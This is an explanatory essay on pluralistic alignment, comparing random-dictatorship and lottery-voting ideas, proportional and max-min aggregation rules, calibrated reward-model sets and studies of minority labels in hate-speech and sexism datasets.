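Average welfare is only one standard for judging how a model treats people who disagree. If 70% of people prefer answer x and 30% prefer y, a model that always gives x pleases as many people as possible, but the other 30% never get the answer they want. Some researchers think the model should give y about 30% of the time instead.

### Three kinds of pluralism

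Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with different values and perspectives. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model adapts its answer to a chosen perspective, such as the user's own. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

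Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. An Overton model would set out the main positions, and a steerable model could answer as a vegetarian would. If 80% of the population sees nothing wrong with eating meat, a distributional model would express that view in 80% of conversations and the opposite view in the rest.

Only distributional pluralism resembles drawing a random rater. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating populations, for instance to test a survey before giving it to real people. Researchers usually evaluate it against survey results, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Matching the population makes a simulation accurate, but using the same rule for a chatbot that everyone shares requires a moral argument.

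### An equal chance of deciding

The argument starts from the claim that people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. If one model has to serve them all and they have equal standing, each person should have an equal chance of deciding what the model does. The model should therefore give each answer with a probability equal to the share of people who favour it.

The step from equal standing to equal chances is the most controversial. Legal scholars and philosophers have debated it as lottery voting, which is random dictatorship applied to politics. *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984) proposed electing each member of a legislature by drawing one ballot at random from the district. A candidate with 60% of the votes would have a 60% chance of winning. A party with 5% of the vote in each of 100 districts would have about a 90% chance of winning between two and eight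 seats, whereas under majority rule it would win none.

In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) extends the idea to decisions that a group makes directly. In one example, three quarters of a society care about saving money, one quarter care about beauty, and they face four decisions where the two conflict. Under majority rule, the larger group wins all four. Tossing a coin each time would give each group two wins on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Drawing one ballot at random and following it gives the smaller group one win on average. Each voter then has the same chance of being decisive, although people in the smaller group are less likely to get their way.

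Majority rule also counts every vote equally, so equality alone doesn't favour a lottery. Saunders's case for a lottery depends on persistent minorities. If five people in a group of nine always vote together, the other four never affect the result. But if majorities shift from issue to issue, everyone can expect to win more often than not. Saunders accepts that majority rule is then fair and may well be better, since a lottery often satisfies fewer people. The case for proportional answers is therefore strongest if the same people keep losing, but a developer can't tell from anonymous labels whether they do.

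Equal chances are also harder to defend when some people have more at stake. Saunders notes that if a decision affects women more than men, justice may require giving women more say. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of AI development, and that these weights should be chosen democratically.

### Too much left to chance

Gibbard complained that a random dictatorship leaves too much to chance. Amar accepted part of this complaint and opposed choosing governors by lottery. If 2% of people vote for eccentrics, a lottery would seat about one eccentric among fifty legislators, who could do little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyse a state. Drawing one rater for a whole training run is like choosing a governor this way. Drawing a rater for each answer is more like choosing a legislature, but someone who asks a single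 important question still depends on one draw.

Amar also opposed lotteries for votes on individual bills, because the losers could resubmit a bill the next day and get a different result. This problem is worse for a chatbot, since anyone can repeat a question with almost no effort. If 2% of people think the model should explain how to make a poison, a proportional model would refuse 98% of the time, but someone who asked 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting the instructions.

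The natural reply is to hold the lottery only among acceptable answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a window of reasonableness for this purpose. Saunders argues that a society should exclude extremist policies because they are unjust, whether 2% or 60% of people support them. This answers the objection, but somebody must first decide which answers are acceptable. Some of the model's most important behaviour would then depend on that decision rather than on population shares.

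Even harmless answers can cause problems if they contradict each other. A company wouldn't want its chatbot to give two customers different accounts of its refund policy, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that randomness is unsuitable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. A developer could keep answers consistent for each user by drawing once per user and saving the result, but a user with an unlucky draw would then keep getting answers they dislike.

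Proportional influence doesn't suit questions of fact. If 30% of people are wrong about the safe dose of a drug, the model shouldn't give their answer 30% of the time. Saunders thinks lottery voting suits conflicts of interest or values in which no option is terrible, and doesn't recommend it for factual disputes. The developer then has to separate factual questions from the rest, which can be difficult. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if significant parts of the population agree with it, so a popular myth could qualify.

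### Serving people who disagree without a lottery

Unlike a legislature, which has to pass one law for everybody, a chatbot can give different answers to different people. Suppose 70% of users want x and 30% want y. Always giving x satisfies 70% of them. A proportional lottery, which gives x 70% of the time and y 30% of the time, satisfies only 58% on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because it often gives users the answer they didn't want. Asking users which they prefer could satisfy nearly all of them.

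A chatbot can also put several views into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to do this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites a suggestion that ordinary chatbots often do this already in their longer answers.

These alternatives weaken the claim that one model forces people to share one answer, but they don't always work. An image generator asked for a picture of a family has to show a particular family, and it may have no information about the user. Always choosing the most popular kind would leave out all the others. A lottery is more attractive here because variety is useful in itself and nobody needs two pictures to match.

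### Trading chance for a consensus

A random dictatorship can also miss a compromise that everyone prefers to the lottery, as it did with the ten raters who shared a second choice. Saunders points out that some compromises please nobody. Giving a project half the money it needs may be worse for both sides than a chance of getting their way. That is a good reason not to force compromises on people, but the objection to random dictatorship still holds when a good compromise is available.

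*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2012) proposes a method for reaching consensus in which each voter submits a consensus ballot and a fall-back ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, one fall-back ballot drawn at random determines the winner.

The two people in the earlier example rank the options A-B-C and C-B-A, and value their first, second and last choices at 10, 9 and 0. Under a random dictatorship, an agreement to vote for B would work only if they trusted each other. If each person instead casts two ballots, both can name B as the consensus and their own favourite as the fall-back. Anyone who abandons the consensus triggers a lottery between A and C, which is worth 5 on average instead of 9. Each person gives up their share of the lottery only if the other does too, so the agreement no longer depends on trust.

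However, one stubborn voter can block the consensus, which makes this version impractical for large populations. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) describes two other methods that aim to give minorities an equal share of power and encourage consensus without relying too much on chance. Later work by Heitzig and others found that average welfare in simulations was comparable to that of common voting methods. In an experiment with real money, a sizeable fraction of participants preferred a chance-based method to plurality voting, but people in the majority strongly preferred majoritarian methods. Users might therefore reject a proportional rule if a developer put it to a vote.

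### Lotteries that follow majorities

Some rules use chance but are not designed to give groups proportional influence. Nash learning from human feedback, for example, is a method for finding a maximal lottery, a policy whose answers raters prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it, so in a 51/49 split the smaller group's preferred answer is never chosen.

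Chance matters when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A-B-C, 35% rank them B-C-A and 25% rank them C-A-B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. In a cycle of three answers, each answer's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. B beats C by 50 points, A beats B by 30 and C beats A by 20, so A gets 50%, C gets 30% and B gets 20%. B has a smaller chance than C even though more people rank B first.

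### Inferring group sizes from vote shares

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for a proportional rule that needs only the vote share for each pair of answers. These shares can't always show how many people rank each answer first. Suppose half of one population ranks A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, while a second population is split evenly between B-A-C and C-A-B. Every comparison splits 50/50 in both populations, but A is the first choice of half the first population and of nobody in the second.

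Vote shares do limit the possible group sizes. People whose favourite is A will choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed A's lowest vote share. Kim and colleagues calculate this upper limit, u, for each answer and make the answer's probability proportional to it:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{u(a)}{\sum_c u(c)}, \qquad u(a) = \min_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

In the five-rater example, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, which are exactly the shares of raters who rank each answer first. The rule also recovers the right shares in the cycle:

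| Rule | Five raters | Cycle with groups of 40%, 35% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | A 60%, B 40% | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% |
| Kim and colleagues | A 60%, B 40% | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% |
| Maximal lottery | A 100% | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |
| Vote shares, highest score | B 100% | B 100% |

It does worse in the two populations with even splits. Every limit is then one half, so each answer gets a one-third chance, and an answer that half the people favour gets only two thirds of its proportional share. With three answers, no rule that uses only vote shares can guarantee more. If there are m answers and every comparison is a tie, some answer must have a chance of 1/m or less, and it could be the favourite of half the population. The best possible guarantee is therefore 2/m of an answer's proportional share, or 10% with 20 answers.

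Kim and colleagues judge rules by four axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** Moving an answer up somebody's ranking never makes it less likely.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer is at least as likely.
- **Population-proportional alignment.** Each answer's probability is at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** The size of a group limits how likely it can make its favourite by lying, and only a group that includes everyone can make it certain.

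Their rule satisfies all four axioms. Maximal lotteries and the usual policy of always giving the highest-scoring answer fail the two population axioms. A random dictatorship also satisfies all four, but vote shares don't contain enough information to run one.

Population-bounded manipulability is weaker than strategyproofness. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a group with 30% of the population can never raise its favourite's chance above 65%, but it may still gain by lying. If a population is split evenly between the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A, and all the A supporters move B to last place, B's limit falls to zero and A's chance rises from one third to one half. C's chance rises by the same amount, so the lie benefits only those A supporters who value B less than the average of A and C.

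Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen language model on simulated preferences between ten colours, and on judgments GPT-4.1 made on behalf of groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The proportionality figures below are for the worst-served group. A value of 1 means that the group's favourite appears at least as often as the group's share of the population would require. The win rate is how often people prefer the trained system's choice to a random film or to the original model's answer.

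| Test | Proportionality, new rule | Proportionality, standard training | Win rate, new rule | Win rate, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.49 | 0 | 60% | 78% |
| Colours | 0.09 | 0 | 62% | 86% |
| Expertise | 0.14 | 0.13 | 76% | 77% |
| Style | 0.50 | 0.38 | 84% | 85% |

Lower win rates are expected, because win rate rewards popular choices. The film results show that the rule can work when there are few options and the vote shares are well measured. The evidence from language models is weaker. The worst-served colour got only 9% of its proportional share, and on expertise the rule barely improved on standard training. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this to noise in how GPT-4.1 sorted answers into groups, and they call measuring proportionality in language models an open problem.

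A developer can also adjust the rule to favour popular answers more strongly. With a slight adjustment, lying raised the chance that a group's favourite film was chosen by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 for Nash learning and 6.1 for standard RLHF. With a strong adjustment, the win rate matched standard RLHF's, but proportionality fell to zero.

### Several reward models instead of one

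*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one answer equals that answer's share of the votes. Two reward models are enough for the five raters. One, with weight 0.6, ranks A over B over C, and the other, with weight 0.4, ranks B over C over A. Together they reproduce every vote share, which no single set of scores can do.

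The developer trains a separate policy on each reward model. The system can then show the user several policies' answers, choose the policy that best fits the user, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. In the five-rater example, the random draw gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, as a random dictatorship would. Halpern and colleagues think random draws are especially useful for creative work. They say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population on highly contested issues.

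A fairly small set of reward models can represent a large population. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error in the vote shares would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the typical error would be ten percentage points or less. But the developer sees only labels, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP). They instead add one reward model at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors.

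The method doesn't require a record of which rater gave which label, but the labels must preserve vote shares. Halpern and colleagues show that using few raters per comparison adds the same amount, on average, to every set's measured error. The right set therefore still has the lowest measured error on average when each comparison has a single random label, whereas with majority labels a wrong set can have the lowest error. In their experiments, every comparison had labels from more than one source.

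Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight reward models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to match vote shares better than any single model that always sides with one answer could. This is a weak comparison, because an ordinary reward model predicts probabilities and can represent a 70/30 split without choosing a side. They didn't train the separate policies, but they checked that the reward models ranked the same answers differently. This suggests that the policies would differ, but it doesn't show that their answers would match the population's.

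Some reward models in a set may represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the most extreme models without losing much calibration. However, they measure how extreme a model is by how often it disagrees with the population, so removing these models could eliminate a harmless minority view and keep a harmful popular one.

Matching the vote share for every pair also doesn't guarantee that each answer is the top choice of the right share of reward models. In the population split between A-B-C and C-B-A, a set of reward models split equally between B-A-C and C-A-B would be perfectly calibrated. A random draw from that set would produce B half the time, although nobody in the population ranks it first, and would never produce A, the favourite of half the population. Halpern and colleagues say developers would need to ask raters for rankings or for the best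 of several answers to rule this out.

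## What happens to minority preferences

A group can lose out in preference learning because it is outvoted on a particular question, even if it is large, or because it is so small that it barely appears in the data. Its members may also have much more at stake than everyone else, or the developer may never have recruited any of them. These problems often overlap, as when the people a slur targets are few, badly affected and absent from the rater pool. Sampling one rater gives each group a chance of deciding in proportion to its share of the pool, which helps some of these groups much more than others.

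### Counting a group's labels

Suppose a developer collects labels on 1,000 similar comparisons. The members of one group always prefer answer y, and everybody else always prefers x.

| Procedure | Group is 30% of raters | Group is 2% of raters | Group not recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-label sampling: labels for y | About 300 | About 20 | 0 |
| Soft labels from five raters: total weight on y | About 300 | About 20 | 0 |
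| Majority of five: labels for y | About 163 | About 0.08 | 0 |
| Random rater at answer time: answers that are y | 30% | 2% | 0% |

A 30% group wins a panel of five if it happens to supply at least three of the raters, which has a probability of

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.163$$

By the same calculation, a 2% group would win about one in 13,000 panels. With a budget of only 1,000 verdicts, panels of five would cover 200 comparisons, and the 30% group would win about 33 of them.

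Keeping a group's labels doesn't mean the trained model will act on them. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer never gives the minority's answer, y, whether the dataset contained 300 labels for it or none. A model that samples its answers can also shrink a small group's share far more than a large one's. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight is 0.5, a model trained on vote shares gives y in 16% of answers when 30% of raters prefer it, and in 0.04% when 2% do.

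The 2% group's 20 labels also look like mistakes. If nobody preferred y but 4% of raters flipped a coin, those raters would supply about 20 labels for y too. The group does better if its members ask distinctive questions and judge the answers themselves, because they may then be most of the raters on those prompts.

### When one group has more at stake

If a group's members always pick the same answer, the table doesn't reflect how strongly they prefer it. Suppose answer X is worth 1 to 70% of people and −10 to the other 30%, while answer Y is worth 0 to everyone.

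| Rule | How often it gives X | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 100% | −2.3 |
| Random rater | 70% | −1.61 |
| Highest average utility | 0% | 0 |

The random rater does better than the majority only because it sometimes picks Y. It would pick Y just as often if the smaller group lost 0.1 from X instead of 10, even though X would then be better on average. Y has the higher average whenever the smaller group's loss is more than 2.3 times the larger group's gain. For a 2% group, the loss would have to be more than 49 times the gain.

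Noisy choices can reveal some of this difference. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, the larger group would pick X only 73% of the time and the smaller group almost never would. X's vote share would fall from 70% to 51%, but X would still win.

Wojtowicz and colleagues trace the worst case for a random dictatorship to this pattern, in which a small group feels strongly and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way. They didn't find the pattern in their four datasets. The risk is more obvious when raters judge offensive language. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out that raters who belong to the group a statement targets often disagree with most other raters about it. If they are a small part of the rater pool, majority voting discards most of their verdicts, just as it discards careless ones.

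*When the Majority is Wrong* proposes predicting which group a text targets and how each rater would judge it, then using both to estimate the view of that group's members. This gives extra weight to the people most affected, but the developer needs to know who gave each label and which groups each rater belongs to.

### Two studies of disputed labels

Research on hate speech and sexism gives some evidence of how much the choice of label matters. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on about half of the posts, and in 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, they were split between hate speech and offensive.

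The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a prediction.

| Training | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Matches minority label, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
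| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 29.1% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 30.8% | 0.648 |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 30.7% | 0.495 |

The last column covers only posts where raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive". Soft labels made the model less confident in its errors on these posts, but barely changed which raters' label it predicted. The increase from 29.1% to 30.8% is about 16 posts out of 950.

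How often the models matched the minority label is more relevant than the fall in accuracy on disputed posts, which Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority, so a model that sided with the minority would also lose accuracy. On a two-to-one split, picking one of the three raters at random would match the minority label a third of the time, and all three models came close to that. Some of those matches are probably accidental, though, since the models were also wrong on about a fifth of the posts where all three raters agreed.

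Averaging the 106 outputs may explain why separate outputs didn't help minorities more. Even if some outputs had learned a minority view, the average could hide it. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest weighting the raters deliberately, as if choosing a jury, but HateXplain doesn't record the raters' backgrounds.

The gains were also small in Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*. Their dataset has 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. They were unanimous on 66% of comments. The researchers trained two Arabic language models on each kind of label, with three runs each. These are the averages on the combined test set of 1,347 comments:

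| Training | Macro-F1 (1 is perfect) | Average error in predicted vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.765 | 24.8 points |
| Soft labels | 0.774 | 23.1 points |
| One output per rater | 0.774 | 22.4 points |

Macro-F1 averages a model's scores on sexist and non-sexist comments. None of the 16 comparisons with majority labels, across models and test sets, showed a clear difference in Macro-F1. Soft labels usually brought predictions closer to the raters on disputed comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones, as happens when a model becomes less certain about everything. None of the models reliably identified disputed comments, so a developer couldn't depend on them to send those comments to a human.

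The dataset was about sexism against women, but each panel had two men and one woman, so the men could outvote the woman on every comment. Soft labels would preserve her vote as a third of the total, but would not give it extra weight to reflect what she had at stake.

Neither study trained a reward model or tested one label per item. The studies show that a classifier can learn from the minority's votes without serving the minority much better, and the same may be true of reward models.

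### Who gains and who loses

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how well different models would serve individual raters. They took the 2,387 raters in Meta's Community Alignment dataset who had made at least 20 comparisons and fitted each person's preferences over 15 features of the AI answers. As before, zero welfare means a model does no better for that person than a coin flip.

In a comparison of three models, one maximised average utility, one was trained on pooled anonymous labels, and one was designed to match a random dictatorship. All three left some people with utility below zero. Following a randomly chosen rater can do this to anyone who is usually in the minority. Someone in a 30% minority on every question gets their preferred answer 30% of the time, compared with 50% from a coin flip.

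The random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than the other two models when people's choices were consistent. These estimates are based on about 57 comparisons per person, and the fitted preferences correctly predicted about three quarters of people's other choices. The researchers may therefore have mismeasured the preferences of some people who appear to lose. Someone who does worse than under a coin flip may also still be better off with the chatbot than without it.

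### Setting a floor on harm

A developer who knows each person's preferences can protect them directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising average welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. If U_n is person n's welfare, w_n their ordinary weight in the average and b_n their floor, the developer solves

$$\max \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge b_n \text{ for every } n$$

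The solution also maximises a weighted average in which person n has weight w_n + η_n. The extra weight η_n is zero unless the person is exactly at their floor, so the method gives more influence only to people who would otherwise fall below it.

A coin flip always meets a floor of zero, but imposing that floor can greatly reduce average utility. If the X-or-Y question above were the only one, meeting the floor for the larger group would require choosing X at least half the time, and meeting it for the smaller group would require choosing X at most half the time. The model would therefore have to flip a coin, which gives an average utility of −1.15 instead of 0.

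With more questions, people can offset a loss on one with a gain on another. Suppose a second question is as common as the first, and the larger group prefers answer P by 3 points while the smaller group prefers Q by 1. The model that is best on average answers Y to the first question and P to the second. Compared with coin flips, the larger group loses 0.5 on the first question and gains 1.5 on the second. The smaller group gains 5 on the first and loses 0.5 on the second. Both groups end up above the floor, so enforcing it does not lower the average.

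In the Community Alignment data, floors removed the worst outcomes but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of this loss came from a few people whose floors were hard to meet. Removing one of them from the data would have made everyone else better off. In general, each equal tightening of the floors lowers average welfare by at least as much as the one before.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a looser rule that allows people to lose something if society gains enough. A parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how public-spirited people should be. A person's loss times 1 − γ must not exceed the gain in average welfare times γ. Moving from a coin flip to always giving Y lowers welfare by 0.5 for each person in the larger group and raises average welfare by 1.15, so the rule permits it if γ is at least about 0.30.

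These rules depend on honest reports. If the floor is a fixed number of points, people can get more protection by exaggerating their losses. Setting the floor as a share of each person's best possible welfare prevents this, but exaggeration would still affect the average that the developer maximises.

### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

Max-min is the rule of making the worst-off person or group as well off as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply it to raters in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They sort raters into groups with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each group, and train the policy to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards.

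Chakraborty and colleagues show why a single reward model can fail a minority. In an experiment with film reviews, most simulated raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. A small language model trained on the pooled labels wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them concise. They also prove that the mismatch between the pooled reward model and a group's own preferences has a minimum size, which grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences get more distinctive.

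Max-min picks Y in the unequal-stakes example because X leaves one group at −10. But it would also pick Y if X were worth 100 to the larger group and −1 to the smaller one, giving up an average of 69.7 to spare 30% of people a loss of 1. The rule also depends on what counts as zero, and people's choices between answers can't determine where zero should be. If the developer measures each group's gain over a coin flip, max-min flips a coin in the original example instead of picking Y.

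In practice, max-min can fail the very small groups that most need it. A 2% group supplies only 600 of 30,000 labels, so its reward model's typical error is about seven times what it would be with all 30,000. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (*SharedRep-RLHF*, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment and found that a minority needed to supply about 20% of the data to do roughly as well as the majority.

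They propose learning the features that people care about from everyone's labels, and using each group's own labels only to decide how much weight each feature gets. They tested this on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted detailed step-by-step explanations. The scores show how well the trained models served the simulated minority:

| Minority's share of raters | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared features | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared features |
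|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Max-min with true preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, but separate reward models did better on mathematics at minority shares of 15% and 20%. Both methods stayed well below what was possible with perfect knowledge of the groups' preferences, even though Mukherjee and colleagues assumed that the developer knew which group each rater belonged to. The simulated groups were also designed to have something in common, which favours sharing. Separate reward models have practical drawbacks too. *MPO* (2025) notes that max-min training takes a lot of computation and can be unstable when the groups'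 aims compete.

### Giving groups different answers

Groups don't need to compromise if the chatbot can give each one a different answer. In the unequal-stakes example, giving X to the larger group and Y to the smaller one raises the average utility to 0.7, which is higher than any single answer achieves. This assumes that people are affected only by the answers they receive.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how to use one comparison per user to learn a policy with a welfare guarantee for each group of users. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap. The method keeps a separate set of answer probabilities for each group, combines those for all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after the user's comparison. With enough data, every listed group gets the same worst-case welfare guarantee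 that Nash learning gives the population as a whole.

The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means it got about 93% of the welfare that the best single rule for that group could deliver, instead of 78%.

A developer can protect a minority while collecting only one label per person, as long as each label comes with the person's group membership. To reach the same precision, the method needs 15 times as many users in total for a 2% group as for a 30% group. The method also has to identify a user's groups when answering, for example from account settings or saved memories. It provides no guarantee for unlisted groups.

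### People who were never recruited

If a group supplies too few labels, the developer can give each of them more weight. A 2% group that supplies only 60 of 30,000 labels would get its proper share if each label counted about ten times, although the result would depend heavily on those 60 labels. If the group supplies no labels, reweighting can't help. A random draw never picks its members, a floor can't protect people whose preferences the developer doesn't know, and max-min covers only the groups in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly notes that training on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors doesn't optimise for society's preferences.

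Even well-chosen raters can't pick the answers they want if they are never shown them. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared the values in their preferred answers with those expressed by 21 language models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

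Recruiting members of a minority as raters can also harm them. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that people from targeted communities help label hateful posts, but this work exposes them to slurs and threats against themselves. They argue that developers should at least pay these raters properly, make participation voluntary, warn them about the content and provide mental-health support.
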